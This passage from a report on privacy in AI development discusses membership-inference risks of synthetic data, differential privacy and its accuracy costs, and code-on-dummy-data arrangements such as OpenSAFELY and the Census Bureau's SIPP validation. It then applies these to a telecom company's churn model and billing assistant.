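Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, an Italian company that sells synthetic data. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, most of whom also work there, reviewed privacy measures and argue that attackers in practice rarely have the access that the strongest attacks need, such as the ability to run the generator. The legal test is which means of identification are "reasonably likely" to be used, and few people would fit 1,200 generators to find out whether one person is in a table.

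The argument works well against the attack on privacy scores, because a university that receives only a file can't query the generator or see any scores. It is weaker against the letting agency. CTGAN and many other generators are free to download, so the agency only has to learn or guess which one the company used. Ward and colleagues advise companies to keep that secret, but a researcher who publishes results from synthetic data normally has to name the generator. Someone searching for "Holland-Netherlands" doesn't need to know which generator was used.

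Similar records are the harder requirement to meet. A letting agency or an insurer may have thousands. A curious relative won't, though they may know the target's row much better.

Scassola and colleagues also dispute the finding by Stadler and colleagues that synthetic data balances privacy and usefulness no better than older methods. In the Scassola tests, some generators did better than adding random noise to the real records. The two results are compatible because Stadler and colleagues instead compared synthetic data with masking that groups values and deletes rows. Scassola and colleagues report that every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data.

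The size of the table also matters. The experiments with the highest success rates fitted generators to about 1,000 records. A generator fitted to 160,000 telecom customers should depend less on each customer. The risk would be much greater for the 300 customers on the company's new plan, although the company would most like extra data on small groups like this.

### Differential privacy

Testing with known attacks can't rule out better ones. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for any attack, including future ones. A computation A, such as fitting a generator, has this property if, for any two tables D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

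P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P is probability. ε (epsilon), the privacy budget, sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result may be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Ingrid Vos's row as without it. The computation has to be partly random to meet this condition.

The formula limits membership inference directly. Let S be all the synthetic tables for which the attacker answers yes. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

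true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

For the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, 1% of candidates being members and δ close to zero, this gives:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Positive verdicts right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 15% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 91% |

With ε = 1, the letting agency learns almost nothing. With ε = 10, the formula rules out hardly anything, although real attacks may still fail, as they did against PrivBayes in the ReMIA tests. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) report that most real deployments use an ε between 1 and 20. If a vendor advertises differential privacy without stating ε, its customers can tell very little about how strong the protection is.

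Each use of the real data adds to the privacy loss. Once the company has fitted a generator with ε = 1, it can produce as many synthetic tables as it likes without adding to that loss. But if it refits the generator every month on mostly the same customers, the ε values add up, to as much as 12 over a year.

### Noise on a count of 3 and a count of 4,000

The simplest way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to counts. One customer can change a count by at most 1, so the Laplace mechanism adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). With ε = 1, the noise falls between about −3 and 3 in 95% of cases.

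Suppose 4,000 customers have a certain mobile plan and 3 have an old landline tariff. A generator usually needs many such counts and has to divide its budget among them. If it needs 100 tables of counts, each gets ε = 0.01:

| True count | ε for this count | 95% of noisy counts lie between | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 3,997 and 4,003 | 0.025% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 and 6 | 33% |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 3,700 and 4,300 | 2.5% |
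| 3 | 0.01 | −297 and 303 | 3,333% |

Even with the small privacy budget, the count for the large group stays roughly accurate, but the count for the three landline customers does not. In about half of all runs, their noisy count is zero or negative, and a generator that treats negative counts as zero will then never produce such a customer. In the other half, it will typically produce far too many. This error is unavoidable, because a count that reliably showed 3 instead of 2 would reveal whether the third person is in the data. A team therefore can't get both strong privacy protection and accurate rare cases from the same generator.

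### What the noise costs a model

Stadler and colleagues measured the cost on the Texas hospital data. They trained models to predict a patient's risk of dying, in five classes, and tested them on real patients from the following year:

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, Bayesian network | 68.0% | 68.9% |
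| Synthetic, PrivBayes with ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

Differential privacy lowered the score by six points with 1,000 records and by half a point with 5,000, on top of the loss from synthesis itself. This fits the arithmetic above, since the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. With 1,000 records, masking scored 70.5%, higher than both generators. An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee, and the noise at ε = 1 would be ten times larger.

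Simple averages lost much more accuracy. Real patients' accommodation charges averaged between $9,000 and $11,000, while the Bayesian network's synthetic patients averaged between $218,000 and $232,000, even without differential privacy. A generator has to be given the lowest and highest possible charge, and the error arose because the researchers had estimated these from another year's records to avoid revealing the real extremes. With the exact range, the average error fell from $215,000 to $9,000, but the attacker's advantage was at least 0.65 for three of the five outliers, however small ε was. The telecom company could avoid this problem for monthly bills, because its price list shows roughly what a customer can owe. It would have more trouble with a column such as unpaid debt, which has no natural maximum.

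### Faulty implementations

The guarantee holds only if the software implements the mathematics correctly. Stadler and colleagues tested the available versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, an adversarial generator with differential privacy, at ε = 0.1. The attacker's advantage should not exceed about 0.1 at that setting, but it was above 0.9 for two of the five hospital outliers.

The researchers read the code and found the same fault in both programs. To save users work, the programs took the possible categories and the lowest and highest values from the real data without adding noise. A patient with a rare category or an extreme bill changed these categories or values, and the change showed up in the synthetic table. After the researchers corrected the programs, most results stayed within the limit, but a few did not, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

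Ward and colleagues also tested PATE-GAN at ε = 1. On the ten datasets where attacks worked best, the attacks detected 19% of members on average without a false positive. A correct generator should make that nearly impossible. But if a test has 100 non-members and no false positives, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, and the formula would then allow a true positive rate of about 8%. Picking the ten worst datasets and the best attack after seeing the results probably explains some of the remaining gap, and a fault in the software may explain the rest. Someone would have to examine the code, as Stadler and colleagues did, to find out.

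Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that even well-tested software libraries have contained subtle errors of this kind, and advise against writing a new one. The telecom company can run a basic check itself by adding an invented customer with a unique plan name and a monthly bill of €9,999 to the table, fitting the generator several times with and without this row, and comparing the results.

### Differential privacy for text

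A company can also fine-tune a language model on its support messages with differential privacy and have the model write new ones. The standard training method calculates how each message would change the model, limits the size of that change and adds noise to the total. This takes much longer than normal training because the program has to process each message separately.

The company has to decide whether to limit the influence of each message or of each customer. If it protects single messages with ε = 1, Tomás Ferreira's one complaint is well protected, but a customer who has written 40 messages in ten years gets a combined ε of up to 40, which guarantees almost nothing. To protect each customer, the program must limit the combined influence of everything one person wrote, and people who write often then contribute less to the model.

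Even then, the guarantee covers only what the model learns from one customer. If 200 customers complain about the same technician by name, the model may well learn the name, because no single message is responsible for it. The company should still mask names before training.

Random noise works better when added during training than when added to the messages themselves. When a program randomises each message separately, the noise has to hide every word on its own. One such method, mentioned under masking, preserved none of the interview facts. In training, the noise is spread over thousands of messages, so patterns that many customers share can survive it.

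### When synthetic data is itself personal data

Fitting a generator involves processing real records, so the telecom company needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose, and has to show that it needs all 160,000 rows. If it copied the records unlawfully, making a synthetic table from them doesn't make the copy lawful. With synthetic data, though, only the people who fit the generator have to see real records. They can work in a closed environment and then delete the copy, while developers, contractors and test servers get the synthetic version.

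Whether the synthetic table is personal data is a separate question, which depends on the EDPB's three risks of singling out, linking and inference. In their 2026 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk with an attack. They treat membership inference as evidence of linking, and successful reconstruction as evidence of all three risks. They conclude that synthetic data without further protection is not anonymous, and that differential privacy can make it anonymous if the company applies it properly.

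The first conclusion is too general. An attack on 1,000 records by someone who owns 10,000 similar ones is weak evidence about a table fitted to 160,000 customers, and the legal test takes cost and time into account. But the opposite claim, that synthetic data is anonymous by nature, is harder to defend. If the table contains even one recognisable person, like the Dutch resident in the census data, that person is exposed even if everyone else is safe. The UK regulator asks organisations to protect such outliers.

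The inference test needs care because a useful table always allows some inferences. If synthetic data shows that customers who phone support three times often cancel, an outsider can guess that Marta Lindqvist may have left. The guess would be just as good without her row in the data, so it reveals a pattern in customer behaviour and nothing specific to her. It becomes a privacy problem if including her row makes the guess noticeably better. Stadler and colleagues measured this difference for hospital patients. For one outlier, attackers guessed the patient's race about equally well whether or not the patient was in the data, so there was little added risk for masking or synthesis to reduce.

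As with coded records, the table could be anonymous for the university but personal data for the company, which still has the real records to compare it with. Publishing it online is riskier, because neighbours, relatives and letting agencies could read it.

Regulators have not set an ε or a maximum attack success rate below which synthetic data counts as anonymous. A company that wants to claim its synthetic data is anonymous has to document its reasoning: which rare values it removed, which attacks it ran on its most unusual customers, which ε it chose and who can obtain the data. It also has to repeat the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve. For a prototype that stays inside the company, it can avoid having to show anonymity by treating the synthetic table as personal data, with a password, a short access list and a deletion date.

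## OpenSAFELY and the US Census Bureau: write code on fake data, run it on real data

A team can write a program using artificial records and still get results from real ones if somebody else runs the finished program on the real records and returns only the resulting figures. OpenSAFELY works this way with family doctors' (GP) records in England, and the US Census Bureau does something similar with records of Americans' earnings. Both serve statistical research rather than AI development, but much of their approach would suit an AI prototype.

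### From dummy data to checked results in OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, a software platform for analysing GP records. After earlier attempts to collect such records in a central database, 3 million people opted out of having their records used for research, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). OpenSAFELY therefore leaves the records in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of GP software, and researchers send their programs there. In the Streams tests, the hospital instead sent the records to the developers.

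A project goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes a dataset definition, which states which patients and which facts about them the study needs.
2. OpenSAFELY fills a table of that shape with random dummy data. Researchers can specify how the values should be distributed, or bring their own dummy data.
3. The researcher writes the analysis in a standard language such as R or Python and tests it on the dummy data. According to OpenSAFELY's *Analysis workflow*, the platform also runs the whole program on dummy data each time the researcher uploads a new version.
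4. The researcher submits the program, and the platform runs it on the real, pseudonymised records inside the supplier's data centre. A public web page lists every job, who requested it and when it ran.
5. The researcher views tables, graphs and log files inside the secure environment, through a tool called Airlock.
6. If the researcher wants to take results out, at least two trained people check that they reveal nothing about any individual.

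The dummy data only has to show whether the program works, and OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that it does not faithfully recreate the real data. Producing it doesn't require fitting a generator to patients' records, so it can't leak them.

The table the program extracts from the real records may have only one row per patient. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives the example of a patient with three prescriptions for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. A study would get the dates of the first and last prescriptions and the number of prescriptions. Researchers have to decide beforehand which facts they need, which the institute presents as a form of data minimisation. The institute also refuses to give researchers large pseudonymised extracts, even inside the secure environment, because patients can often be identified from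 them.

### OpenSAFELY's users and remit

By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects, leading to over 100 published outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). Until February 2026, when the service opened to other research, all projects except a few pilots had to concern COVID-19.

NHS England, the controller for the service, is running the wider version as a pilot until 31 March 2027. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists the permitted purposes as research, clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance. Projects on planning or public health policy need separate agreement, including from the doctors' organisations. The January minutes of the platform's oversight group (OpenSAFELY, 2026) record that over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the service, that its contract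 with NHS England would expire in November, and that the renewal was being hurried through.

Each project now costs £25,000. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) set a 30 April deadline for applications and promised decisions by 31 May. But the GP representatives who advise on applications were still reviewing them on 23 June (NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)*, 2026) and reviewed more in August (NHS England's *PAG minutes*, 2026), so some decisions must have come well after the promised date.

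A bigger obstacle for an AI team is that OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* forbids neural networks, random forests, gradient boosting and language models without exceptional prior permission, even if the researcher does not plan to release the outputs. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, is one of the most common ways to build something like the churn model. So OpenSAFELY is a precedent for organising access to records, but it has not shown that the arrangement works for training models.

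### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

In the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), the US Census Bureau asks households about their earnings and benefits. The bureau linked the answers to tax and social security records to produce the Gold Standard File, a confidential file on about 783,000 people. Because it couldn't publish the file, it made a synthetic version, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, first in 2003 and most recently in 2018.

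The generator replaces one column at a time with values drawn from a regression model of that column, which uses the columns already replaced as predictors. The bureau ran the process four times and gives researchers all four files so they can account for the randomness in each.

Researchers apply for access, download the files and write their programs. Census staff then run the programs on the Gold Standard File, check that the results disclose nothing about individuals and send them back. This process, called validation, is free, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* strongly urges researchers not to publish without it.

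In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, Stanley and Totty (2024), who both work for the Census Bureau, ran the same analyses on the synthetic and real files. The median difference between the synthetic and real results was 8% for descriptive statistics such as averages, and 24% for regressions, which estimate how one thing changes with another. In a later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, they report that the regression figure falls to 12% when one analysis of disability insurance is excluded.

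They also compared what a researcher would have concluded from 94 of the regression estimates. An effect counts as clear here if it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it:

| Synthetic result compared with the real one | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, equally clear or unclear | 56 | 60% |
| Different direction, but no clear effect in either file | 3 | 3% |
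| Clear effect in the real data only | 31 | 33% |
| Clear effect in the synthetic data only | 2 | 2% |
| Clear effects in opposite directions | 2 | 2% |

The synthetic data rarely showed effects that weren't in the real data, but it often missed effects that were. That is reassuring for a researcher who has found an effect in the synthetic file, but a team that uses synthetic data to decide which ideas to test on real records would drop some good ones. The 94 estimates all concern earnings, and most test well-known relationships such as the pay gap between men and women, so the percentages may not hold for other subjects.

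Two kinds of analysis did worst. When Stanley and Totty added outside data to the file after synthesis, the synthetic and real results were almost unrelated, because the generator had not been trained on the new column. Studies that follow the same person over time also did badly, probably because the generator modelled how much people earned each year and not how their earnings changed. The telecom company could make both mistakes. If it adds a column of network outages to a finished synthetic table, the outages will be unrelated to who cancelled. If its generator models each month's support calls separately, the synthetic data may not include customers who never used to phone and have now phoned four times.

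Stanley and Totty regard their figures as a floor for what synthetic data can achieve, since better generators now exist. That seems fair for the averages, but a newer generator would still have no information about a column added later.

### What researchers did with the synthetic files

For most of the time it was available, the synthetic data was hosted on a server at Cornell University. Vilhuber, who helped run the server, counts about 300 registered users by the time its last public version shut down in 2022 (*Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, 2024). Many only tried the data out, and almost none of the published articles used the synthetic results. In a comparison of six validation requests from the server, two of which used the SIPP data, the average overlap between the real and synthetic margins of error ranged from 10% to 87%, so researchers had good reason to wait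 for the real figures.

Vilhuber concludes that the synthetic data failed as a replacement for the confidential records but was good enough for writing and testing programs. For an AI team, this is an argument against spending months on a realistic generator. If the team will run everything on real records before it believes a result, random dummy data with the right structure may be enough, as in OpenSAFELY. Vilhuber expects that users would accept lower-quality synthetic data if validation took only hours.

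At first, the Census Bureau returned results within weeks, while access to the confidential files themselves took many months. The delays grew after the bureau introduced new disclosure rules.

Many programs also failed on the real data. Some researchers had typed a number from the synthetic results into their program instead of having the program calculate it. Others had used software that the bureau's computers lacked. Staff had to find the faults by hand or send the program back. Vilhuber's remedy is to package each program in a container, a file that holds the program and all the software it needs, so that it runs the same way on any computer. OpenSAFELY already checks programs on dummy data at every upload, which should catch many of the same faults.

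The Census Bureau set up a new process in July 2024. Users download the synthetic files to their own computers and send in programs, which staff process in two batches a month. Simple results from a clean program can come back in seven business days, but the bureau doesn't guarantee that. It also limits how much output it will validate per project. The bureau's web page, last revised in July 2025, still offered the service.

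### A closed environment for the telecom company

The telecom company has an advantage over Oxford's researchers and the Census Bureau's users because it already holds the records and runs the systems where a finished model will be used. It needs a server that its developers can send programs to but can't log in to, and one or two people outside the team to check the output.

| | Churn model | Billing assistant |
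|---|---|---|
| Developers work with | 5,000 invented customers, with the real columns and known oddities | Tariffs, invented questions and matching invented invoices |
| Runs in the closed environment | Training on 160,000 customers, testing on 40,000 | Answering 300 real questions about real invoices |
| Comes out | AUC, number of departing customers found, the same for large groups such as landline customers | Share of correct answers, number of mistakes of each type |
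| Stays inside | The model and each customer's score | Questions, invoices and answers |

The developers should ignore the performance of a churn model trained on the invented customers. They only need to check that the program reads the table, trains, and produces a score. They can measure how well the model predicts when they run the program on the real data.

Totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 customers the model ranks highest have cancelled. A developer reruns the same test without Ingrid Vos, and the count falls to 119. It can only fall if she was one of the 120, so the developer knows that she cancelled. The company can prevent this by fixing the test set in advance, so that nobody can leave people out, and by logging every job, as OpenSAFELY does.

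Repeated testing also makes the model look better than it is. If 20 equally good versions would each find 120 of 400 on average, and their results varied independently, the best result would be about 137. Results vary less when the versions are tested on the same customers, but the bias remains. The developers should compare versions on part of the 160,000 and use the 40,000 once, at the end. For intermediate versions, the checkers could release only whether each new version beat the old one, which reveals less than the exact figures. Stanley and Totty describe a similar option for synthetic data, called verification, in which the provider reports how close a synthetic result is to the real one without releasing the real one.

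The company needs a small test set of real questions for the billing assistant. Billing staff, who already have access to the invoices, choose 300 at random from the past month and write down the right answers. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours. If the assistant gets 255 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 81% and 89%. Somebody has to approve the set and give it a deletion date. Whoever prepares it can cut the sentence about the hospital from Tomás Ferreira's message, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

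The assistant also has to run inside the environment, on an open model, because every question to a hosted model would send real invoices out of the environment.

The company still has to justify training on 160,000 customers' records under the GDPR, just as it would have to justify fitting a synthetic data generator to them. But the records never reach a laptop, a contractor or a forgotten test server like Digi's.

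### Letting the trained model out

Exporting a trained model can expose personal data, just as exporting a synthetic data generator can. To prevent this, Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers train and test models inside its research environment and take out test statistics, but not the models themselves.

Some research environments would like to release models, so somebody has to judge whether a model is safe. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, argue that the usual output checks can't deal adequately with the risks. A checker can spot a table cell that covers only two people, but can't spot a customer's data by looking through a file of model weights. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking models "very much a specialist activity" for now.

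The telecom company can mostly avoid the problem by moving the churn model straight from the closed environment to the production system, where the customers' records already are. The developers then never need a copy. Staff who phone the 500 customers at the top of the list see their names, but they could already see those.

An assistant fine-tuned on support messages is harder to contain, because it could repeat memorised text to the public even if the model never leaves the company's servers. The company would have to leave real messages out of the training data, or mask them and then test what the model outputs.

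### Delays, hidden errors and unexpected data

The most obvious drawback is waiting for outputs to be checked. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that checkers aimed to review each request within seven days and that the median project had made two requests. An AI team that tries a new version every afternoon would make dozens. Suppose the telecom team submits 40 jobs and two people each spend half an hour checking every job. That takes 40 hours, or about €2,000 at the €400 a day assumed earlier for masking, half the price of the masked copy. Setting up the server costs extra the first time, though later projects can share it. The delay may matter more than the money. If checkers look at outputs once a week, a team with three weeks left before a demonstration gets three attempts, and it will be tempted to ask for a copy of the database instead.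 Same-day checking would probably help the company more than a better generator.

Errors are slow to fix when nobody on the team can see the record that caused them. OpenSAFELY asks researchers to have their programs write log files, but error messages usually print the value that caused the problem, so a message about a surname in the street field would reveal the surname. Someone therefore has to check the logs before they leave the secure environment. The telecom team can write its program to report only the column, the pattern and the number of rows, for example "birth date, 00/00/0000, 14 rows", and then continue with the remaining rows. A developer can add a similar row to the invented data and fix the fault there.

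This works for one error at a time. If a program contains three faults and each hides the next, it takes four runs to get a result. At the Census Bureau's two batches a month, the three extra runs add about six weeks. A program that skips bad rows and lists all the patterns at the end needs fewer runs, but it may skip so many customers that the result is wrong, so it has to report how many it skipped.

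Faults that don't stop the program are worse because they don't appear in any log. In the June minutes, the GP representatives warned researchers from Oxford about inclisiran, a cholesterol-lowering injection. There is no code for giving a patient this drug, so some practices may record a general code for an injection and type the drug's name in the free text, which OpenSAFELY does not show to researchers. A study that counts codes would run without errors but miss those patients. The researchers learned of the problem because doctors who know how practices keep records read their application.

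This arrangement hurts exploration most. An analyst who can scroll through the telecom company's customer table may notice that dozens of people cancelled on the same day, and find out that a competitor had opened a shop that week. A developer working with invented rows wouldn't see that pattern, so they would have no reason to look for a cause. The Bennett Institute sees an advantage in this, since researchers have to start from a hypothesis and can't keep adjusting their analysis until they get a result they like. That is a good reason in medical research, but a team that doesn't yet know whether its idea can work has no hypothesis worth protecting.

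Counts can fill part of the gap. OpenSAFELY has an online tool that shows how often GPs across the country use each medical code, and the telecom company could publish similar figures for its developers, such as cancellations per day and support calls per plan. For the rest, it could ask two analysts who already work with the billing database to look through a few hundred records and describe what surprises them, without sharing the records. They will still miss things because they have to guess which oddities matter to a program someone else is writing.
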